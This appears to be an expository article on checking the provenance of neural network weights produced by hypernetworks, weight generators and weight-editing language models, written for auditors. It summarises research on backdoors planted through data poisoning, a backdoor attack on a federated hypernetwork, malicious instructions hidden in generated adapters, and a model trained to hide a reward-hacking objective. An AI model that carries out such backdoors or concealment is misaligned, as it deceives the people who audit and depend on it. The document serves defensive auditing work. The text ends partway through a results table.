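# Trust and provenance for neural networks whose weights another network produced

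## What it means to check where a model's weights came from

A neural network is a mathematical function that contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights determine what the network computes, so two networks with the same layout of layers and connections can do different tasks, such as translating French or playing chess. Engineers have mostly obtained weights by training a network on data, but some networks now get them from other models. For example, a network can output a second network's weights after reading a document, a language model can rewrite weights number by number, and software can merge several existing models by arithmetic. A model that outputs or edits another model's weights is called a generator, and the other model is called the target model.

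A model's provenance is the history of how it was made. Buyers, auditors and regulators care about it because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights. A mid-sized language model has several billion of them, all unlabelled. So people ask about the model's history instead, and above all about its training data. That question is much harder to answer when another network produced the weights.

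### Weights, base models and adapters

Training usually starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. A loss function scores how wrong the network's outputs are on some examples. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, draws a small batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction. One step, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, describe it, is

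$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{\partial L(x_i)}{\partial w}$$

where $w_t$ is the list of weights after $t$ steps, $x_1,\dots,x_b$ are the examples in the batch, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size.

Few organisations do this from scratch for a large model. They take an existing base model and fine-tune it, which means continuing the same kind of steps on a narrower set of examples. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each new task leaves behind another complete copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a cheaper way. They froze the base model and trained only a small addition to it, an adapter. For one weight matrix $W_0$ of the base model, the adapted matrix is

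$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the adapter acts. The rank $r$ is small, so the adapter holds far fewer numbers than $W_0$. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical matrix dimension and uses a rank of 8. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers, while its adapter holds 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.39% as many. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

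An adapter's owner can distribute it as a separate file, or add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W_0$ and store only the sum. The combined model runs exactly as fast as the base model, but it is harder to audit because its file doesn't separate the adapter from the base.

### Backdoors

The main worry in this subject is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret pattern called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data, which means secretly adding documents that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour.

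Planting a backdoor in a language model takes surprisingly few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, and the models wrote coherent text until the trigger appeared and gibberish afterwards. The researchers chose gibberish, a fairly harmless output, because they could measure it during training. They also fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them, and there too the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

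### Identity, process and behaviour

Asking whether a model can be trusted combines three separate questions: whether its weights are the declared ones (identity), how they were made (process), and what they do (behaviour). An answer to one rarely answers the others, though people often treat it as if it does.

Identity is the easiest property to check. A publisher can post a hash, a short value computed from the file that changes if any digit of the file changes, and a customer can recompute it after downloading. But if the publisher trained the model on poisoned data, the hashes will still match, and the customer will have an exact copy of a backdoored model.

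Knowing exactly which weights a model has does not always establish how it was trained. Take a model with a single weight $w$ and a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(w-x)^2$ on each data point $x$. The gradient is $w-x$, so a batch containing 1 and 5 moves $w$ exactly as far as a batch containing 2 and 4, since both average to 3. Two datasets with no point in common can therefore produce the same weight. Thudi and colleagues showed that something similar is possible for standard models and datasets, to within a small error at each step. They were studying machine unlearning, the removal of someone's data from a trained model. A company could replace that person's data with other examples in its training records and claim to have removed it without changing the model, and the weights would be consistent with both the original and the altered records.

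Later work suggests that this kind of forgery is harder to get away with. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) bounds the volume of possible data points that could imitate a given gradient to within an error $\epsilon$. Under fairly mild assumptions, that volume shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$ or faster. Here $d$ is the dimension of the data and $r$ (unrelated to the adapter's rank) is roughly the number of directions in which the data can vary with little effect on the gradient. If $d-r$ is 100, demanding ten times the precision shrinks the volume by a factor of $10^{50}$. A forger must then use unusual data, which statistical tests could detect. This helps only an auditor who has a training log to test, because the weights alone don't include the training batches.

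Behaviour and identity also come apart, because different weights can compute the same function. Consider a network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons, the intermediate units between input and output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,-2x), \qquad y = 3h_1 + 5h_2$$

Two weight files can have different hashes and still compute the same function. For example, a network with one input, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output might have incoming weights (1, −2) and outgoing weights (3, 5). Swapping the two neurons changes these to (−2, 1) and (5, 3), which changes the file and its hash but not the output for any input. This is called permutation symmetry, and it gives a layer of ten neurons 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that convolutional networks and the attention layers of language models have the same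 redundancy. Low-rank adapters, which add a product $BA$ to the base model's weights, have a further redundancy. For any invertible $r$ by $r$ matrix $M$, where $r$ is the adapter's rank, $BM$ and $M^{-1}A$ have the same product as $B$ and $A$, so two adapter files can differ in every number and still make the same change to the base model.

A failed hash check proves that the file has changed, but the model may still be the same. Anyone comparing two models weight by weight also has to match up their neurons first.

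### What training data gives an auditor

Process evidence has mostly meant training data, and a good experiment has tested how useful that data is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the errors of reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. They invented 52 such errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where it does not belong, and taught the model about them through synthetic documents. They also trained it to conceal that it was exploiting them. Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective through the small set of documents that described the errors. The fourth had only black-box access, meaning that it could send inputs and read outputs, and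 did not find the objective.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes from the result that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. That is probably right, but the game cannot quite establish it, because the fourth team lacked both the data and white-box access (a view of all the weights). Marks and colleagues also caution that the search may have been unrealistically easy, because a few documents stated the incriminating facts plainly.

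An auditor with the entire dataset would still have to know what to search for. In the training data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, the 250 poisoned documents came to about 420,000 tokens (word fragments) out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. The order of the data matters too. Thudi and colleagues recount earlier work in which an attacker changed what a model learned merely by choosing the order of clean examples.

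Traits can also pass through data in which a reader would find no sign of them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, instructed one model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a second model on what remained. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the first model had a broad tendency towards harmful answers, about 10% of the second model's replies to neutral questions were harmful. The effect required the two models to have the same or a closely matched base, so the data alone was not enough to transmit the trait.

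Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) have since narrowed this finding in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In the open models they studied, the transfer rose and then fell as the adapter's rank increased, and it vanished under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the model's opening instructions. One model, fine-tuned on numbers generated by a model that loved wolves, mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers with its usual opening instructions and 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. "Artifact" may be too strong a word for neural networks in general, since Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The narrower finding is still a concern here because most current weight generators for language models produce adapters, and a preference triggered by a particular phrase resembles an unintended backdoor.

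### Where the evidence goes when a generator makes the weights

Suppose an insurer wants a language model that knows its claims manuals. It has an open base model and sends the manuals to a vendor. The vendor runs them through a hypernetwork, a network trained to output another network's weights, and gets an adapter in seconds. The vendor then merges this adapter with one from a public repository that makes the model more polite to customers. Next, a language model corrects how the insurer's model handles dates by editing some of the merged weights directly, a technique known as weight-space programming. The insurer receives a single adapter file and perhaps a signed statement of how the vendor made it.

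The starting point is not fanciful. Wang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Position*, list three systems, Text-to-LoRA, Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, that already generate adapters for base models of 2 to 8 billion weights. For one weight matrix, the change that the insurer's file makes to the base model is

$$\Delta W = \lambda_1\,\Delta W_1 + \lambda_2\,\Delta W_2 + E$$

where $\Delta W_1$ comes from the hypernetwork, $\Delta W_2$ from the public adapter and $E$ from the language model's edits, and the vendor chose the proportions $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The insurer can compute the total. It cannot split the total into its parts without further information, any more than one can recover the items on a bill from the sum at the bottom.

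If the insurer asks what data the adapter learned from, no single dataset is the answer. No gradient step ever changed $\Delta W_1$, the part the hypernetwork produced. Wang and colleagues describe a generator as sampling from a conditional distribution $p(W \mid A, C, R)$, where $W$ is the weights, $A$ is the architecture, $C$ is a condition such as a task or a document, and $R$ covers the training recipe and the lineage of the models behind the generator. A user may supply only $C$, in which case the generator determines $R$ internally. The insurer supplied only its manuals, which don't contain most of what an auditor would like to see.

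Much of the provenance of generated weights lies in the generator's training data. Wang and colleagues warn that a generator trained on finished models can "inherit proprietary weights, backdoors, biases, or contamination". In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested four such generators and found that they mostly reproduced or blended the models they had trained on. For one that generates small networks encoding 3D shapes, 94.4% of the outputs lay within a distance of 10 of some training model, although no two training models lay within 50 of each other. None of the four was a hypernetwork like the insurer's, which learns from performance on tasks instead of from finished models. The copying result therefore does not carry over directly to the insurer's hypernetwork, but that hypernetwork also depends on hidden training data.

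The input manuals are the only evidence the insurer holds, and even they are not fully reliable, because the vendor may have shortened or reformatted them before feeding them to the hypernetwork. The relevant record is the exact text the hypernetwork received.

Hypernetworks are typically deterministic, so the same network and document give the same adapter, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Someone with access to the hypernetwork could therefore repeat the step and compare the results. Diffusion models make weights by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, which is fixed by a number called the seed. Each seed gives a different result, so nobody can repeat the run without knowing the seed. The choice of seed can also affect which traits a model picks up. In number-sequence experiments by Nief and colleagues, the seed used to generate the data affected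 whether a trait passed to the second model much more than the seed used in training did.

A vendor can also ship a model with an unwanted property by selecting among a generator's outputs, without tampering with the generator, the input or the weights. Suppose 1% of the outputs have the property by chance. A vendor who draws 300 samples has a $1-0.99^{300}$, or 95%, chance of getting at least one that has it, and can ship that one. An auditor who repeated the recorded run would get an exact match but learn nothing about the other 299 samples. With a deterministic hypernetwork, the vendor could do the same by varying the wording of the input and choosing among the results.

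## Networks that generate weights for other networks

The hypernetwork in the insurer's example comes from a line of work about ten years old. David Ha, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le named the idea in *HyperNetworks* (2017), where they trained a small network to output the weights of a larger one. In one version, the small network's input was a short list of numbers representing a layer, so one small network could generate weights for many layers. Trojan and Gębala use the same approach in *HypeLoRA* (2026), where a hypernetwork takes a code for each layer of the language model RoBERTa and outputs an adapter for that layer.

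Document-to-adapter systems changed the generator's input to text, so after one round of training the generator can produce a new adapter for any document or task description a user supplies.

### From a document to an adapter

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) built such a hypernetwork for Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion weights. The base model processes the document and, at every layer, computes a list of numbers called a hidden state for each token. A manual of 3,000 tokens therefore gives 3,000 hidden states per layer. The hypernetwork receives these hidden states instead of the text.

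The hypernetwork then has to turn an input of any length into matrices of a fixed size. For an adapter of rank $r$, it uses $r$ learned queries. In the simplest form, each query gives every token a score, and the hypernetwork averages the hidden states according to those scores. This produces $r$ lists of numbers, regardless of the document's length. An output layer turns each list into one row of $A$ and one column of $B$, and the hypernetwork repeats the procedure for every layer of the base model. The base model then runs with the adapter added to its weights in the usual way, except that the scale for each layer is learned. The user can now ask questions about the document without putting it in the prompt.

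*Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a plainer version of the output step. It condenses the document into a single list of numbers $h$ and computes

$$A = \tanh(W_A h), \qquad B = \tanh(W_B h), \qquad \Delta W = \frac{\alpha c}{r}BA$$

Here $W_A$ and $W_B$ are learned, and the generator rearranges the first two results into matrices of the right shape. The function tanh keeps every number between −1 and 1. With the paper's settings ($r = 4$, $\alpha = 8$, $c = 0.01$), the factor in front of $BA$ is 0.02. Each number in $BA$ is a sum of four products, so it lies between −4 and 4, and no weight of the base model can change by more than 0.08. This limits how far a faulty generator could change any single weight, but small changes to millions of weights can still greatly change the model's behaviour.

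The same formula shows why these systems generate adapters instead of full matrices. Suppose $h$ has 1,000 entries and one matrix in one layer of the base model is 4,096 by 4,096. At rank 4, the generator outputs 32,768 numbers, and $W_A$ and $W_B$ together hold about 33 million weights. To output the full matrix, the generator would need almost 17 billion weights.

Doc-to-LoRA handles long documents by splitting them into chunks of about 8,000 tokens. It makes a rank-8 adapter from each chunk and stacks the results, so that the total change is

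$$\Delta W = \sum_{k} B^{(k)}A^{(k)}$$

Each chunk adds its own term, which the other chunks don't influence. If the vendor delivers the stacked matrices as they are, an auditor could switch off one chunk at a time to find which part of a manual causes a problem. The first chunk, for example, corresponds to the first eight rows of $A$ and the first eight columns of $B$. Once the vendor merges the adapter with another one and stores only the sum, as in the insurer's case, the auditor can no longer separate the chunks.

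Some later designs drop this separation between parts to get better answers. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) feed their generator a learned mixture of the hidden states from all layers. The generator then produces the adapters for all layers jointly, so each adapter can depend on the others.

### The training objective

The training of Doc-to-LoRA compares two copies of the same base model. One has the document in its prompt. The other has only the generated adapter. For a document $c$, a question $x$ and an answer $y$, training looks for the hypernetwork weights $\phi$ that solve

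$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(c,x,y)}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(y \mid x, c)\ \|\ p_{\theta + H_{\phi}(c)}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the base model's weights and $H_\phi(c)$ is the adapter. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they agree. Only $\phi$ changes during training, and $\theta$ stays frozen. The gradient still has to pass through the frozen base model, because the hypernetwork can influence the answers only by way of the adapter.

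Charakorn and colleagues trained their hypernetwork on about 3.2 million passages, most of them educational web text. A larger model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote ten questions for each web passage, and the base model answered them. Gemma therefore influenced every adapter the hypernetwork produces, along with the hypernetwork and the base model, but the adapter files contain no record of its role.

Other generators learn from reference answers by raising the probability of each correct next token. In a comparison halfway through training, the version trained with a KL-divergence loss scored 0.819 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and the next-token version scored 0.763, where 1 is the score of the base model with the passage in its prompt.

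All the training questions concerned the document, so the objective did not penalise the hypernetwork for damaging the model's answers to other questions. To measure the effect, Charakorn and colleagues gave the hypernetwork text unrelated to the questions. When the text was the single sentence "You are a useful assistant", the adapted model scored 0.096 on SQuAD questions, while the base model with the same sentence in its prompt scored 0.201. A book chapter caused a smaller drop, from 0.175 to 0.126. Slow, document-by-document training on the same texts caused no drop. The researchers suspect that the hypernetwork learned to generate weights suited only to questions about the document, and they suggest adding unrelated questions to the training data. Until that is done, the insurer would have to test its adapted model on ordinary questions as well as on claims.

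### How well generated adapters work

On SQuAD, Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5% of the score that the base model gets with the passage in its context. In another test, the model had to recall a four-digit number hidden in filler text. The hypernetwork was trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, but accuracy stayed close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, well beyond the base model's context window of about 8,000.

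On real long documents, the relative score was 0.857 for 2WikiMultihopQA, which asks questions that combine several facts, but only about 0.5 for two other collections. The method is reliably faster than ordinary training on generated questions. Generating an adapter for the long documents took about a fifth of a second, while ordinary training took more than a minute.

Text-to-LoRA, an earlier system from some of the same researchers, takes a short description of a task as input. When Charakorn and colleagues tried it on documents, it stored facts poorly, which they attributed to its narrow training data. SHINE, which takes documents as input, appends learned "memory" tokens to the text, collects the tokens' hidden states at every layer, and uses a network that passes information between layers to turn those states into an adapter.

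*LatentSkill* (2026), which turns written instructions for AI agents into adapters, directly compares Text-to-LoRA and SHINE on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. With the instructions in its prompt, the base model, Qwen3-8B, completed 52.9% of tasks in familiar settings and 56.0% in new ones. Adapters from Text-to-LoRA gave 50.7% and 47.8%, and adapters from SHINE gave 59.3% and 61.2%. LatentSkill's own adapters gave 74.3% and 69.4%.

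LatentSkill's generator has the same architecture as SHINE, and all three generators learned from the same recorded runs of a stronger agent. The main difference was that LatentSkill's generator had first trained on about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub. Apparently because of this earlier training, the same instructions and base model produced adapters that differed by 15 percentage points in familiar settings. An auditor who saw only the instructions could not predict this difference.

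Zhong and colleagues report that their generator answers questions about documents better than earlier hypernetworks do, but not as well as a base model that has the text in its context.

### Compiling a written specification

*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypernetwork for small programming tasks that are hard to reduce to rules, such as picking out the log messages that need attention. A developer describes the task in ordinary language, and a model with 4 billion weights rewrites the description as a short statement with a few worked examples. A second model of the same size, the compiler, takes both texts and outputs a rank-64 adapter for a fixed model of 0.6 billion weights, called the interpreter. This takes 2.33 seconds on the researchers' server. The adapter is a 23-megabyte file, and the program runs on a laptop without an internet connection.

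The adapter contains about 38.5 million numbers, but the compiler does not choose them one by one. For each type of matrix in the interpreter it has 64 ready-made $A$ matrices and 64 ready-made $B$ matrices, and it outputs only the proportions in which to mix them:

$$A = \sum_{n=1}^{64} a_n A_n, \qquad B = \sum_{n=1}^{64} b_n B_n$$

The interpreter has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices in each, so the specification determines 28 × 7 × 2 × 64 = 25,088 proportions. The compiler's training fixed everything else. Anyone with the ready-made matrices can check whether an adapter is a mixture of them, allowing for rounding, and a match would be strong evidence that this compiler made it. But tampering with one ready-made matrix could affect nearly every program compiled afterwards.

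On FuzzyBench, the researchers' own test set, the interpreter gave exactly the right answer 73.78% of the time. It scored 9.84% without an adapter, and Qwen3-32B, a model about fifty times larger, scored 68.70%. These figures overstate the compiler's performance because GPT-5.2 wrote both its training examples and the test examples. A fairer comparison used 1,618 specifications that members of the public had typed into a demo. The interpreter scored 50.68% on these and Qwen3-32B scored 51.85%, which is still a good result for such a small model. Exact matching also undercounts correct answers. When the researchers checked 100 outputs by hand, they accepted 65, but only 48 of the 100 had counted as correct under exact matching.

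The short restatement of the task is the only part of a compiled program that a person can read. Zhang and colleagues call the adapter opaque and compare it to a compiled binary in ordinary software. If anything, an adapter is harder to inspect, since a disassembler can turn a binary back into exact instructions and nothing similar exists for adapters. A program could pair a harmless restatement with an adapter that does something else.

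### Generating every weight at once

All the systems so far leave the base model's own weights alone. Another family of generators produces complete networks. DeepWeightFlow, a system from 2026, does this with flow matching, a method better known from image generation. Its training data consists of finished networks, each written out as one long list of weights $w_1$. Training pairs each list with a list of random numbers $w_0$ and picks a point on the straight line between them, $w_t = (1-t)w_0 + t\,w_1$. A neural network $v$ learns the direction from the noise to the trained weights:

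$$\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\ \big\| v(w_t, t) - (w_1 - w_0) \big\|^2$$

Because of permutation symmetry, DeepWeightFlow first lines up its training networks by reordering their neurons. To generate a new network, it starts from fresh noise and follows $v$ in small steps from $t=0$ to $t=1$.

The method produces working image classifiers, such as ResNets and vision transformers, without further training. These classifiers usually have between a few hundred thousand and a hundred million weights, far fewer than the billions in a typical language model. Because there is no manual or specification to inspect, an auditor would need the collection of training networks and the random starting point, and would want to rule out the copying that Zeng and colleagues found in earlier generators of this type.

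### How generated adapters differ from trained ones

Generated adapters do not look just like fine-tuned ones, so auditors can't assume that what they know about fine-tuned adapters also applies to generated ones. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) made separate adapters for individual passages from SQuAD. They produced each adapter with a hypernetwork, by fine-tuning on the passage itself, or by fine-tuning on questions and answers about it.

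| Base model | Source of the adapters | Average size | Average cosine | Share in leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Doc-to-LoRA | 30.2 | 0.144 | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fine-tuning on the passage | 5.6 | 0.005 | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fine-tuning on questions | 3.5 | 0.014 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | SHINE | 209.4 | 0.888 | 88.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuning on the passage | 8.5 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
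| Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuning on questions | 6.1 | 0.025 | 2.6% |

The size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. The cosine compares the adapters for two different passages, and is 1 if they change the weights in the same direction and 0 if the directions are perpendicular. The last column, computed from the spectrum of the whole collection of adapters, gives the proportion of their total squared size that lies along the single direction that fits them best.

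Fine-tuning moves the weights in an almost unrelated direction for each passage. The hypernetworks move them much further, and in partly the same direction every time. The last two columns are nearly one finding, because if $n$ adapters have equal size and every pair has cosine $\rho$, the leading direction holds a share of $(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$. Yang and colleagues sampled 500 passages, so for $\rho = 0.888$ the formula gives 88.8%, the same as the measured value.

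If the passage-specific parts of SHINE adapters are unrelated to one another, about 89% of an adapter's squared size comes from a change that is the same for every passage, and the passage accounts for the other 11%. Zhong and colleagues similarly found that the document-dependent part of their adapters occupies a small portion of the whole. The shared part might generally push the model to answer as though a document were in view. That would fit the damage that irrelevant text did in the Doc-to-LoRA experiment, but nobody has established it. An auditor with access to a generator could estimate the shared part by averaging its adapters for many unrelated documents, then test that average by itself.

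Yang and colleagues studied only two generators, each on a different base model, so the figures don't show that SHINE's design causes more alignment than Doc-to-LoRA's. Their spectra describe collections of adapters, so they don't show how well a detector would work on the spectrum of a single adapter. However, a detector tuned on fine-tuned adapters might flag a benign SHINE adapter because it is about 25 times the expected size.

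### Compromised generators and poisoned inputs

A compromised generator can corrupt every model it produces, including those for customers whose documents are clean, whereas a poisoned training run normally corrupts one model.

The evidence that this works concerns a different kind of hypernetwork. In federated learning, many participants train together without sharing their data, and in one variant a central hypernetwork generates a personal model for each of them. Lai, Phan and colleagues simulated 100 participants training image classifiers in *How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?* (2022). Some of the participants were malicious and sent updates that steered the hypernetwork towards a backdoored model. With one malicious participant, the backdoor worked on an average of 43.92% of images containing the trigger across all the personal models, compared with 10.58%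 for ordinary data poisoning. With 20 malicious participants, the new attack's success rate was 75.70%.

Accuracy on normal images was about 6 percentage points lower than in a clean run. The server would have had trouble noticing the drop, because it had no clean run for comparison. Lai and colleagues also tried a defence that trims suspicious updates. It helped against small numbers of attackers, but with 15 or 20 the backdoor still worked more than half the time.

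Nobody appears to have published a similar test on Doc-to-LoRA, SHINE or any other system that turns documents into adapters. The 2022 result applies only partly to these systems. Its attackers had to influence the hypernetwork from outside, through their updates, and a customer who only submits documents can't do that. A dishonest vendor controls the whole training run, so it would have an easier job than Lai and colleagues' attackers did. The large shared component in generated adapters is an obvious place for a backdoor, but this is an inference from how the systems work.

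An attacker can also use the hypernetwork's input. If a chatbot's prompt contains a document with a malicious instruction, the instruction normally loses its effect when the conversation ends, and anyone who kept the prompt can search it. Once a hypernetwork has turned the document into an adapter, the effect lasts as long as the adapter is in use, and the instruction no longer appears in the prompt. *LatentSkill* lists as an advantage that instructions stored as weights are less exposed than readable text. This helps a company protect its procedures, but it also makes malicious instructions harder for an auditor to find.

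An experiment by Charakorn and colleagues suggests that a hypernetwork trained to store facts will also store instructions, at least weakly. They gave the question to the hypernetwork and left the passage in the prompt, reversing the usual setup. The adapted model never received the question as text, yet its answers recovered 0.587 of the wording of the correct ones, compared with 0.185 for a base model given the question but not the passage. The answers were wordy, and the experiment involved no attack. Still, a generator trained only on documents had encoded a request in the weights. Charakorn and colleagues propose storing safety instructions this way, and harmful instructions could be stored the same way.

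Some hypernetworks let the operator control safety through the input. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, built one that generates an adapter from a set of safety policies on subjects such as privacy or misinformation, which the operator can switch on or off individually. Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful text, classified 97.6% of a 7-billion-weight model's responses to harmful prompts as safe when all the policies were on, up from 80.0% without an adapter. When the researchers switched off the policy that matched a prompt, the model reasoned about that policy less and its safety rate generally fell. The rate fell less for violence, probably because the base model's training already covered it. The switches are meant for operators whose users are subject to different rules. But an adapter generated with the privacy policy off has the same format as one generated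 with it on, so a buyer who never sees the switches could easily receive the wrong one.

The input can also be text that no person wrote or checked. *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a supervisor model writes a diagnosis when an AI agent fails a task. A hypernetwork turns the diagnosis, the system prompt, some examples and earlier feedback into an adapter for the next attempt. On ALFWorld, this raised the success rate by 13.9% over Reflexion, a method that puts such feedback in the prompt. Each adapter replaces the last, which limits the harm from a bad diagnosis. However, Wen and colleagues also merge adapters from separate tasks into a permanent one that helps with new tasks. If a misleading web page caused a failure and shaped the diagnosis, its influence could end up in the permanent adapter, several steps away from any text that an auditor would think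 to check.

### What someone needs to regenerate an adapter

Generating an adapter takes seconds, so checking one by generating it again takes far less computation than repeating a training run. The person doing this needs at least the generator's version, the exact input, the random seed and the numerical settings.

The record should identify the exact version of the hypernetwork, because a name such as "Doc-to-LoRA" can refer to several. It should give a hash of the hypernetwork's weights and another of the base model's, because the base model computes the hidden states that the hypernetwork receives. It should also identify the code. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the interpreter means retraining the compiler, so the two models work only as a pair.

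The exact input is the text after any shortening or reformatting, and the places where the software split it into chunks. For *Program-as-Weights* it includes the developer's original description and the restated task, and for *Compliance2LoRA* it includes the position of every policy switch. In Wen and colleagues' system, the input is a history of the recent feedback that each adapter depends on. Yang and colleagues' method combines the internal representations of several documents before generating a single adapter, so the record would have to list every document.

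Reproducing an adapter can require a seed even when the hypernetwork is deterministic. Trojan and Gębala describe a variant that fills the $A$ matrices with random numbers, keeps them fixed and generates only $B$, so nobody could reproduce its adapter without the seed or a copy of $A$. Flow matching needs a seed for its starting noise, and a language model that restates a task may need one if it samples its words.

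Numerical settings matter because computers round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Doc-to-LoRA can generate its layers all at once or one by one. The two modes are mathematically equivalent but scored 0.857 and 0.844 on 2WikiMultihopQA, and Charakorn and colleagues attribute the difference to low-level arithmetic. A rerun in the other mode could therefore fail a hash comparison even if nobody tampered with the weights. The record should state the mode, numerical precision, software versions and processor type, and the two sides should agree in advance on an acceptable difference. The same rounding problem affects cryptographic proofs that a generation step took place.

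The record also has to cover any changes made after generation. Zhang and colleagues compress their adapters from 162 to 23 megabytes by storing each number less precisely, so the file a customer receives differs slightly from what the compiler produced. Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026), in *Compile by Training*, train the generated adapter for another 100 steps on examples that other models wrote for the task. Their finished package contains the adapter, a prompt template, the original specification and details of the interpreter, which is more than most model files include. To reproduce the adapter, someone would also need the training examples, their order and the training settings.

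Even a complete record is useless if the generator no longer exists. Many customers will use a generator as an online service. A vendor who replaces it with a better version has to keep the old one, or deposit a copy with someone else, for as long as anyone relies on the adapters it made.

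## Language models that write and edit weights directly

The generators described so far were trained to produce weights. The insurer's vendor also used a general-purpose language model, which corrected the handling of dates by directly changing some of the merged weights. Researchers first reported in November 2026 that language models can do this. Older methods did parts of this work with fixed procedures, and an outsider can follow every step of them.

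### Fixed recipes for editing and compiling weights

Each layer of a typical language model contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose last matrix $W$ turns a list of activations $h$ into an output $Wh$. ROME, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, replaces a single fact by changing one such matrix. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes how the software finds the right place: it adds noise to the model's internal states, restores them one by one, and notes which of them bring the correct answer back. It then adds a rank-one matrix, the product of a column $u$ and a row $v^\top$, so that the output becomes

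$$(W + uv^\top)h = Wh + (v\cdot h)\,u$$

The number $v\cdot h$ is large when the model is processing the subject of the fact and close to zero otherwise, so the layer adds $u$, which moves the output towards the new answer, mostly for that subject. MEMIT extends the method to thousands of facts at once. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) notes that both methods compute their edits from statistics gathered while the model runs and from target vectors found by gradient descent.

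Tracr, a compiler from 2023, produces the weights of a whole network from a program that a programmer writes in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers (the usual design for language models) compute. It was designed to provide test cases for interpretability tools, since the program gives the correct explanation of the network in advance. An auditor can also check how the weights were produced, because anyone with the program and the compiler can repeat the compilation.

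### The MIT experiments

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2 November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at MIT replaced the fixed recipe with GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. They gave Astra the weights of other networks and asked it to describe what a network did, repair one, or write a new one. Astra was not allowed to use gradient descent.

Their eight experiments gave Astra very different kinds of access. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (Honnibal, 2026) classified these the next day, and the table follows that classification. A forward pass here means one run of the network on a batch of inputs.

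| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Raw weights | 4 of 4 correct |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | Raw weights | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair the controller of a simulated car | 172,000 | Raw weights and a recording of one failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks for three games | 20,000 | The games' rules and source code | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
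| Name a text model's language and the parts that copy earlier text | 7.2 million | Python | Correct for 3 of 3 models |
| Write a network for Go on a small board | 1.5 million | Python, 0 to 50 forward passes | Beat trained networks |
| Pick out the flattering model from a pair | 270 million | Python | Failed |
| Same task | 270 million | Python and attention patterns on up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 pairs correct |
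| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 800 million | Python and 50 forward passes | 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500 |

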